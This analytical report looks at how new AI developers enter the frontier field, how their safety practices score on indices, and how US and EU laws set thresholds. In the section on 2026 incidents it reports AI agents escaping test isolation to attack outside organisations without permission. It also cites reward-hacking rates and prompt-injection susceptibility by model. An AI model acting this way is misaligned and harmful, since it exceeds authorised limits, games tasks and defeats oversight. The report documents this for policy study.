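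The cheapest way to enter is to download an open-weight model. Since January 2026 the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' looser estimate of less than a year. Both comparisons may overstate the open models' ability somewhat if their developers aim for high test scores, or if the models have learned a stronger model's answers without all of its underlying ability.

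### Founders and parent companies with their own money

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and funded it with his own money and that of other investors. By the end of 2025 the company had computing power equivalent to 600,000 or 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI and probably more than a million for Anthropic. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

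xAI has also become a landlord. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of its older data centre, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15bn a year. Musk's money therefore created a new competitor and, a few years later, extra capacity for an existing one.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had helped to start. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, co-founded Project Prometheus and funded it with JPMorgan and BlackRock. *The Virgin Unicorns* reports that the company had raised $16.2bn without a product.

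Founders who fund their own companies don't have to persuade anyone else that the plan is sound, so self-funding selects for wealth and determination. It would let in rich people who wanted to spend years on safety research as well as those who thought such research pointless. Neither group has to show results by the next funding round, which at least lets them be patient, but no outside investor can stop them if they want to go faster.

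### Suppliers that pay for a customer

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply most of its computing, and Microsoft did the same for OpenAI. These partnerships mostly helped companies already in the field before 2023. Newer companies have more often raised money from chip makers. In 2026 Nvidia put $5bn into Safe Superintelligence, a company with no product, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Semafor suggested that Nvidia could be seen as paying for a customer, since much of the money would come back to it as chip purchases.

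A supplier can gain from such a deal even if the start-up never makes a profit, so it has reason to prefer companies that will use a lot of computing. This preference is at best neutral towards safety, because a developer that stops training for three months to investigate a worrying test result needs fewer new chips in the meantime. But suppliers also want customers that last, and a serious accident could put a developer out of business.

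### National and regional backing

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, was an early investor, and in September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, invested €1.3bn. Mistral has also raised money from American venture capital firms, but its location is a large part of its appeal to European governments and businesses that don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

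This route selects entrants by nationality, and few countries have reached the frontier through it so far. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in the Epoch AI data that Poleg uses in *Old/New*. Even China has trouble turning money into compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

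A government that backs a national developer may also regulate it. It could make safety work a condition of its funding, but it would have a reason to go easy on a company it wants to succeed.

### Investors who bet on researchers

Most of the newest entrants are neolabs: companies that put research first, usually with founders from the large laboratories, and that raise money before they have products or revenue. Four well-known ones have quite different plans:

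| Company | Founders | Money raised | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence (June 2024) | Ilya Sutskever and others | $8bn by October 2026 | A safe superintelligence as its only product |
| Reflection AI (2024) | Former Google DeepMind researchers | $2bn in October 2025 | An open model |
| Thinking Machines Lab (February 2025) | Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, and others | About $2bn in July 2025 | AI that is safer, more reliable and more widely useful than rivals' systems |
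| Discovery Loop (August 2026) | Jeff Dean, former chief scientist of Google, and three colleagues | $1.2bn in December 2026 | Automating the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and evaluation |

Counts of neolabs vary by source. A frequently quoted figure of 29 neolabs and $23bn comes from The Economist. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reported that the 29 were founded over two years and that fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Singh's article doesn't list the 29 or explain how The Economist chose them.

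Other counts are much higher. Radical Ventures, an investor in Discovery Loop, counted more than 40 neolabs that had raised $40bn over three years. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 that had raised $94.3bn since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), which carries a Chinese version of the firm's report. Leonis included robotics companies and laboratories that apply AI to science. The Economist must have used a narrower definition, because Project Prometheus and Safe Superintelligence have together raised $24.2bn, more than its total for all 29.

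The average is about $790m per company in both The Economist's count and Leonis's. That would cover roughly one week of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending includes serving customers, which a laboratory without a product doesn't have to do, but the gap is still large. Even Safe Superintelligence has raised only about a fifth of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

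Neolabs have entered the field without reaching the frontier. In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when six of them would first have a frontier model, meaning one of the top five on a recognised index or one that independent experts judge to be in that class. Its central estimates were April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. For Discovery Loop, which had not yet closed its first round, the estimate was January 2038, with a range from June 2029 to never. Forecasts with ranges this wide are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company can raise a billion dollars and still be far from competing with OpenAI.

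### What investors look for in a neolab

Neolabs have no sales for investors to examine, so investors judge them by their people. Leonis found that a neolab's valuation depended on its founders, who was willing to join or endorse them, and even how eager other investors were to take part. 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) gives the example of Lin Junyang, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models. He left Alibaba in March 2026 and registered a company in May. By August investors valued it at about $2bn, although it had no product.

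According to in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), investors think such people leave because commercial pressure in the large laboratories allows less room for research without an immediate payoff. Their examples include new model designs and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability is partly a safety subject, so a company working on it might do useful safety work even if its founders left for other reasons.

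A safety mission evidently doesn't stop a company from raising money. Safe Superintelligence promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities, and Thinking Machines raised its $2bn while saying it wanted to build safer systems. It's much less clear that investors were paying for the mission. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025) notes that nearly two-thirds of Thinking Machines' staff had come from OpenAI. Those hires would have attracted investors whatever the company said about safety. Three months after Thinking Machines' round, Reflection AI raised the same amount to build an open model.

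In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026, several investors explained what they wanted from neolab founders, and none mentioned safety. Dave Munichiello of GV, an investment firm, wondered whether founders wanted money or impact, and whether they would stay for ten years. His worry was reasonable, because Thinking Machines had lost two of its founders to OpenAI that month and another to Meta the previous October.

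In Akerlof's terms, investors can see a founder's research record but not how much care the founder will take. A famous researcher who resigned over safety and one who resigned to escape safety reviews might look equally attractive. Whether neolabs make the field more or less careful depends on which kind leaves the incumbents more often, and funding totals can't show that. (How the entrants compare on published safety commitments is a separate matter.)

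Even a well-funded neolab could be judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it causes, because it may have spent most of its billion dollars on chips and salaries by the time it has a dangerous model.

### Funding after August 2026

By early May 2026, venture capital funds had invested $18.8bn that year in AI start-ups founded since the start of 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited by in.gr. The 2026 total was on course to exceed the $27.9bn that companies of a similar age raised in 2025.

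Large funding rounds continued after August. In September, Emulate, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise up to $700m, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. Flapping Airplanes, which tries to train models with less data and computing power, then raised $1bn without a product on sale, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Its previous round, in January, was $180m.

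Discovery Loop is probably the best test, because its fundraising lasted all autumn. In September it was reportedly seeking $1bn. It closed its round in December with $1.2bn, and co-founder Jeff Dean said investors had wanted to put in more than the company would take, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). The investors included Alphabet, the parent company of Google, which Dean and his co-founders had just left.

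There is little sign that famous researchers found it harder to raise money. Less famous researchers may have, but this would be hard to detect because companies announce the rounds they close and rarely mention the ones that fall through.

### Who has been kept out

The emphasis on track record makes it difficult for people who have never worked at a large laboratory to enter the field. Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception. Ben Spector was a PhD student at Stanford when he pitched it to investors, and its first 11 employees included an 18-year-old still in high school. But Spector already had a strong reputation in AI research, Dean invested in the company, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, advised it.

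Universities have lost ground in both hardware and staff. Companies owned 80% of the large AI supercomputers in an Epoch AI study, up from 40% in 2019, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Wall Street Journal that he had not seen so much turnover in his ten years of teaching, and worried about who would train the next generation. Ermon himself had just raised $50m for a neolab called Inception. Researchers who stay in universities can still study and adapt open-weight models, but they depend on companies to keep publishing the weights.

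Non-profits also struggle to raise enough money because they can't offer investors a share of future profits. Some train smaller models, as the Allen Institute for AI does, and others work on safety methods without building frontier models. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 but set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing and staff than it expected to get from donations.

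## The safety commitments of early and late entrants

Several groups publish comparisons of AI developers' safety practices. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Until 3 June 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it has a whistleblowing policy. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

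| Company | Score | Founded | Main source of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2021 | Amazon, Google and other investors |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2015 | Microsoft and other investors |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2010 | Google, its owner since 2014 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 2004 | Its own advertising revenue |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | 2019 | Venture capital and a share listing in 2026 |
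| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | 2009 | Its parent company, Alibaba |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 2023 | Elon Musk and other investors |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 2023 | European and American investors |

The letters round down, so OpenAI got a C because 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, averaging 0.48 compared with 1.67 for the other six. If scores were unrelated to age, these three would rank lowest about once in 84 times. That figure overstates the strength of the pattern, because anyone who looks for a trait shared by the bottom three of nine companies will probably find one. Founding dates also only roughly show when a company entered the field. Alibaba Cloud released its first Qwen model and Meta its first Llama model in 2023, although Meta had run an AI laboratory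 for a decade.

Capital explains much less. xAI is among the best-funded developers, yet it scored below the much smaller Z.ai. Meta and Alibaba are also rich and scored poorly. The three highest scorers are all well funded, so a company may need money to do well on the index, but money isn't enough.

### Other explanations for the low scores

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The newest company in each country is also its lowest scorer (xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China), so nationality may explain part of the gap but not all of it. The Future of Life Institute warned its reviewers that voluntary commitments are rarer in China partly because companies there answer to the state in other ways. For example, they must file their algorithms with a regulator and pass security assessments before launch. But China has no binding national rule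 yet that deals specifically with the risks of frontier models, so these requirements only partly replace a safety framework.

Mistral blames the index's treatment of open-weight models. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that this penalises open-source work like its own, because businesses that use its models can build in their own controls. The complaint has some merit, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and a company that publishes its weights can't really prevent this. But such a company can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Meta published a framework while its main models were open-weight. Among the four companies that mainly publish open-weight models, the two from 2023 again score lowest. xAI also scored badly, even though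 it kept its leading models closed.

Writing a safety framework doesn't take many people. Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, has published one, while Z.ai, which told the institute that it had more than ten technical staff working on safety, has not. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon takes more people and money, so a lack of staff may explain some of the failing grades in risk assessment, though it is a poor excuse for xAI, which could afford to hire.

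The best rival explanation is probably the institute's survey. Four of the nine companies didn't reply to its 35 questions: Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These were also the four lowest scorers, so not replying matches the ranking even more closely than age does. Companies could also use the survey to share unpublished information, as Google DeepMind did with its internal whistleblowing policy. A company that didn't reply may therefore have missed out on marks for work it actually does.

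Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba Cloud gives a rough test of whether answering the survey raises a company's score. Both are Chinese companies that publish open weights and have no safety framework. Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba didn't, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Answering therefore can't raise a score much by itself, unless Alibaba's better results on safety benchmarks offset the effect.

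The reviewers' own views may also have affected the grades. Axios pointed out that several of them are prominent campaigners on catastrophic risk, and a company that thinks such risk is overblown was unlikely to impress them. Mistral is the most dismissive of the nine companies. But leaving out the existential safety domain and averaging the other five letter grades changes the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

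### Older editions and other rankings

The pattern is weaker in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies, ahead of Meta. Both xAI and DeepSeek got a D, and only Alibaba Cloud got a lower grade, a D−. Mistral wasn't included. Outside the top three, then, newer companies did not do noticeably worse than older ones.

If the December letter grades were rounded down in the same way, xAI's score fell by at least 0.35 in six months and DeepSeek's by at least 0.53. These are the same two companies, so a selection effect can't explain the declines. The companies may not have become less careful, because the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and had recruited one new reviewer. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time. Some of xAI's decline does reflect real events,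 as the reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors.

Benchmarks don't depend on anyone answering a survey. The institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists the results of a test based on government regulations and companies' own policies, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Company | Benchmark score, November 2025 |
| --- | --- |
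| OpenAI | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.79 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.74 |
| Meta | 0.71 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.40 |

The two companies from 2023 again rank lowest. DeepSeek's poor result may be partly due to timing, since its model dated from January 2025 and Anthropic's from September. Alibaba's open-weight model beat Google's, so publishing the weights evidently doesn't prevent a good result.

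Researchers at Stanford and three other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies. IBM, which is more than a century old, scored 95. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. These scores fit the pattern of older companies doing better, but Meta scored low for a developer of open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were only in the middle. Like the scores for the White House commitments, the index measures how much companies disclose, not how careful they are.

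Of these comparisons, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) fits a pattern by company age least well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of such policies, counted twelve companies that had published one in December 2025, including xAI. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were the four index companies missing from the list, and two of them are older than xAI. All four publish open weights and none is American, and each of these traits predicts a missing policy better than age does.

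xAI's policy is one of the weaker ones, though. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, and xAI's was not among them. It did have conditions for halting deployment. The reviewers for the 2026 index added that xAI hadn't said who makes the decision when a model crosses one of its thresholds, or what must happen next.

Companies that sign a safety commitment do not always fulfill it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and more joined later. Mistral signed but still had no framework by June 2026. DeepSeek, which never signed, had none either.

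Modest evidence suggests that the developers founded in 2023 take less care than the older ones. It covers only three companies, which differ in almost every other way, and much of it comes from a single index.

### Companies founded for the sake of safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all gave safety as a reason for being founded. Their founders could argue that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, so it's better to have careful people among the leading developers. A careful company can show that safety work is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to claim otherwise. It can also attract researchers who care about safety and give governments a working example to copy.

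The index partly supports this. Six of its nine companies began as AI start-ups in 2015 or later. Of these, OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47, and the other four average 0.58. Anthropic is two years younger than Z.ai and scored three times as high, so among start-ups the founders' stated purpose predicts the score better than the founding date. But Musk has also warned about AI for years and personally supported a Californian safety bill, and the reviewers found a gap between what he says and what xAI does.

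There is also some evidence that good practices spread. Anthropic published the first of the policies that METR compares in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. By December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of this, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197*. But OpenAI and Google might have published their safety policies even without Anthropic, perhaps a little later, because METR was promoting such policies and governments were asking for them.

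One reply is that a careful company is still a competitor, and that even a well-meaning extra team can push the others to take fewer safety precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Several reviewers for the 2026 index described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Both companies got a D+ for existential safety, the best grade in that domain.

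The founders' intentions also may not last. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips has to please investors and customers, and the people who cared most about safety may leave. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* advised OpenAI to rebuild the safety staff it had lost and show renewed commitment to its original mission. A year later the index's reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group.

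Companies can resist drift on some issues. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. An act that costs a company money is better evidence of its values than a published policy. But the same reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work, after reports linked its model to an air strike on a school in Iran.

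Safe Superintelligence isn't yet evidence for either side. It hasn't released a model that anyone could test, and it wasn't on METR's list of twelve companies with published policies.

### Weaker promises to pause

According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause if their models came too close to certain danger levels, but by June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those promises. This is the clearest sign of drift in safety commitments. Two of the four companies were founded with safety as a stated aim.

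The new versions of these commitments often depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own. Under the new policy it will consider a pause, and it may justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks and safeguards with those of its rivals. Anthropic's board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve any decision in which that comparison plays a major part. The policy also improves on the old one by adding a roughly annual outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures.

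OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards to account for risks that other developers' models already create. OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, if it publicly acknowledges the change and if its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other developers. These are real limits, but the framework still ties OpenAI's standards to other companies' behaviour.

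Suppose a careless company catches up with the leaders and releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals' computers. If the leaders had promised to hold back such models whatever anyone else did, those promises would still apply. But if their promises depended on what competitors did, each leader could argue that its own, slightly safer version adds little to the danger. The least careful company near the frontier may then affect the whole field, even if most entrants are careful.

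That would be an incentive effect, and the wording of the policies is fairly direct evidence that companies take rivals into account. It doesn't prove that new entrants caused the change, which could also have come from investor pressure or a belief that the original promises were unworkable. The rivals that OpenAI and Anthropic watch most closely are presumably each other and Google, the three highest scorers on the index. This supports the argument that a careful entrant adds another competitor to the race more than it supports the fear of careless newcomers.

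Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, thought the race was getting worse. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that companies had backed away from commitments to release systems only with safety measures suited to their capabilities. Another reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular for undermining frameworks throughout the industry. If Anthropic's example helped spread these policies, its retreat could plausibly help weaken them.

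Some of the same companies have asked for a pause that would bind everyone, as the Future of Life Institute noted. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this option in June 2026, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms. Their position is at least consistent, since a company that fears losing ground would prefer a joint pause to pausing alone, but it also requires nothing of them until the others agree.

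### The incidents of 2026

A developer's safety promises would be useful if they predicted its conduct. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations without permission during badly configured tests going back to April.

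The two highest scorers on the index both let their agents reach outside systems, though the index's evidence predates these disclosures. This doesn't prove that safety commitments are worthless, because the companies that score highest can have the worst public records for reasons that have little to do with care. Their models are more capable, and a weaker model might have tried the same thing and failed. They also run more tests of dangerous abilities, which is where these accidents happened, and they may tell the public more about what went wrong.

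In a hypothetical example, one company runs 1,000 hacking tests, its agents escape in 0.5% of them, and it reports all 5 escapes. Another company runs 20 tests with an escape rate of 5%, so it expects 1 escape, but it does not report any. The public sees five incidents at the first company and none at the second, although the second company's agents are ten times as likely to escape in any given test.

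The incidents still matter, because connecting a hacking test to the real internet by mistake is careless, however honestly a company reports it. They also show a gap in the index. Companies disclose little about the security around their models, so the reviewers could say little about how well a test environment would contain a model. The leaders weren't the only companies to have trouble. The 2026 index also mentions an incident at Alibaba in which an AI agent acted without permission, which the reviewers thought Alibaba had handled properly.

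The two companies then acted more cautiously than their weakened promises suggested they would. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. A company with a weak promise to pause may still pause after a serious accident, but these cases don't show whether it would do so before one.

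Tests that treat all developers alike are better evidence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs models from many companies through the same private tests. One of them measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for several others:

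| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Z.ai, Nvidia and the Chinese company Moonshot were among the worst. This ranking broadly agrees with the safety index. But one of the two Google models cheated about eight times as often as the other under the same safety framework, so a company's commitments are weak evidence of how any particular model will behave.

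The results also depend on the kind of failure. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Two of Google's models were the most resistant, following the hidden instructions less than 3% of the time within 15 attacks. One of Nvidia's open-weight models followed them 94.3% of the time, although Nvidia is a rich, long-established company with a published safety policy.

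### Companies without a grade

Nearly all the neolabs are missing from these comparisons. The Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have released some of the most capable models, based on a public leaderboard from April 2026, and also considers region and past inclusion to some extent. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have no grade. The index therefore covers entrants that got close to the frontier and omits the dozens that may never get there.

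External audits could eventually fill part of the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A neolab without a frontier model might well fall outside such a demand, even though it is forming its habits now.

Companies that never entered are even harder to study. In the example of the 100 companies, an entry cost of $7bn keeps out 27 of the 30 careful ones, so only 3 of the 24 entrants (12.5%) are careful. A researcher who graded all 24 entrants perfectly would learn nothing about those 27. The same field could have arisen if only 12.5% of the candidates had been careful and the entry cost had kept out careful companies and the others at the same rate. In that case, lowering the cost would not change the careful share.

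## Thresholds and licences in AI laws and bills

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The laws that have passed let anyone start and impose duties once the company's model or revenue crosses a threshold. Some American politicians want to require approval before a company releases a model, or even before it trains one. In December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

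| Measure | Status | Coverage | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law, in application since August 2025 | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | Law, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; main duties also need $500m in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
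| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Main duties as in California | Similar to California's |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law, audits start in 2028 | Main duties as in California | Similar, plus an annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for revenue and spending | Reports, then audits, then continuous outside assessment |
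| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $100m of training compute and $500m of annual earnings from the system | Keep the ability to shut the system down |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Advanced models | Approval before release |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Bill | The most powerful systems | Permit before training; no superintelligence at all |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Meet government safety standards |
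| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Every "AI company" | Charter to operate |

The three state laws are very similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 largely copied the states' definition of a "large frontier developer", which requires a company to meet both the compute and the revenue thresholds. In California, a smaller company that passes 10^26 operations must still publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1m per violation, apply only to large developers. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States* that Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

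The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. A company that crosses it must notify the European Commission, but it can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to justify the extra duties.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. All of them start at 10^26 operations, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

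| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50m of revenue and at least $1bn of spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of spending | Retain a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

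The bill therefore licenses inspectors, not developers. An inspector would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1bn of property. An inspector that thinks such an incident is imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could suspend models from developers in every tier, but only very large developers would have an inspector required to report an imminent incident.

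The July bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the revision would also require audits of AI systems that help build new ones, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

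### Four developers and the same rules

Take four invented developers:

- The incumbent sells a model trained with 10^27 operations. It earns $30bn a year and has spent $40bn on AI development in three years.
- The neolab has spent $3bn and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Investors value it at $20bn, but it has released nothing and has no revenue.
- The foreign developer earns $300m a year and publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.
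- The start-up has $10m and adapts the foreign developer's model for accountants.

| Measure | Incumbent | Neolab | Foreign developer | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties of the three state laws | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU duties above 10^25 operations | Yes | Once it offers the model in the EU | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Highest tier | Lowest tier | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | No | No |
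| National AI Charter Act | Charter from Congress | Charter from Congress | Unclear | Charter from a new agency |

The state laws treat a neolab that has spent $3bn much like a start-up that has spent almost nothing. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), a $500m revenue threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Of these, only xAI has entered the field since 2023, and it already has one of the world's largest stocks of chips. The main American duties apply to other companies only after they have grown.

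These laws can therefore have little selection effect on who enters the field, though they may still have an incentive effect by making incumbents more careful. Founders who expect to succeed will also expect to owe these duties one day, but this is unlikely to deter many of them, because a company with $500m in revenue can afford to write a safety framework.

Compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small entrants, which is a good reason to exempt them. A cost of $5m a year would be 1% of revenue for a company just over California's threshold, but half of all the money the accountants' start-up has. As in the example of the 100 companies, a flat cost can drive out careful developers faster than careless ones. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act in a published statement, arguing that tying coverage to large research investments leaves smaller innovators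 free to build.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A neolab could train a very capable model, use it internally to speed up its own research and never sell anything. It might also be judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the damages if it were held liable for a serious harm. Liability would then be a weak deterrent, and a revenue threshold would exempt the company from the rules that might make up for that.

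Which developers the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would cover depends on how their final texts define a frontier model. If either defined it only by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the neolab would face the same rules as the incumbent, and the foreign developer would not be covered unless it trained a model above that threshold.

The National AI Charter Act is the only one of these proposals that would clearly affect the start-up. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, modelled it on federal bank licensing. An AI company worth at least $1bn would need Congress's approval to operate, a smaller one would need a charter from a new agency, and both would have to renew every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The framework doesn't define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters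 for AI Companies* (2026) points out, so it's hard to say how many thousands of businesses it might cover.

Jayapal's proposal would also change how entrants raise money. It would bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would prohibit cross-equity stakes. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence and Google's in Anthropic seem to be the kind of deal it is meant to prevent, though much would depend on the wording. xAI presumably could not remain in the same company as its data centres.

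### Measuring a company by what it spends

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had used revenue alone to set the duties of developers above 10^26 operations. Those duties were light at $50m in annual revenue and heavy at $500m. A laboratory with no revenue had no duties, however much it spent. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observed that in practice almost every developer was either "large" or exempt.

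The July bill removed the revenue test from the lowest tier, so the neolab would at least have to report serious incidents. It also combined a large spending test with a small revenue test for the middle tier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had earned $60m in three years and spent $1.5bn would have to publish a framework and be audited annually, though it would fall far below California's threshold.

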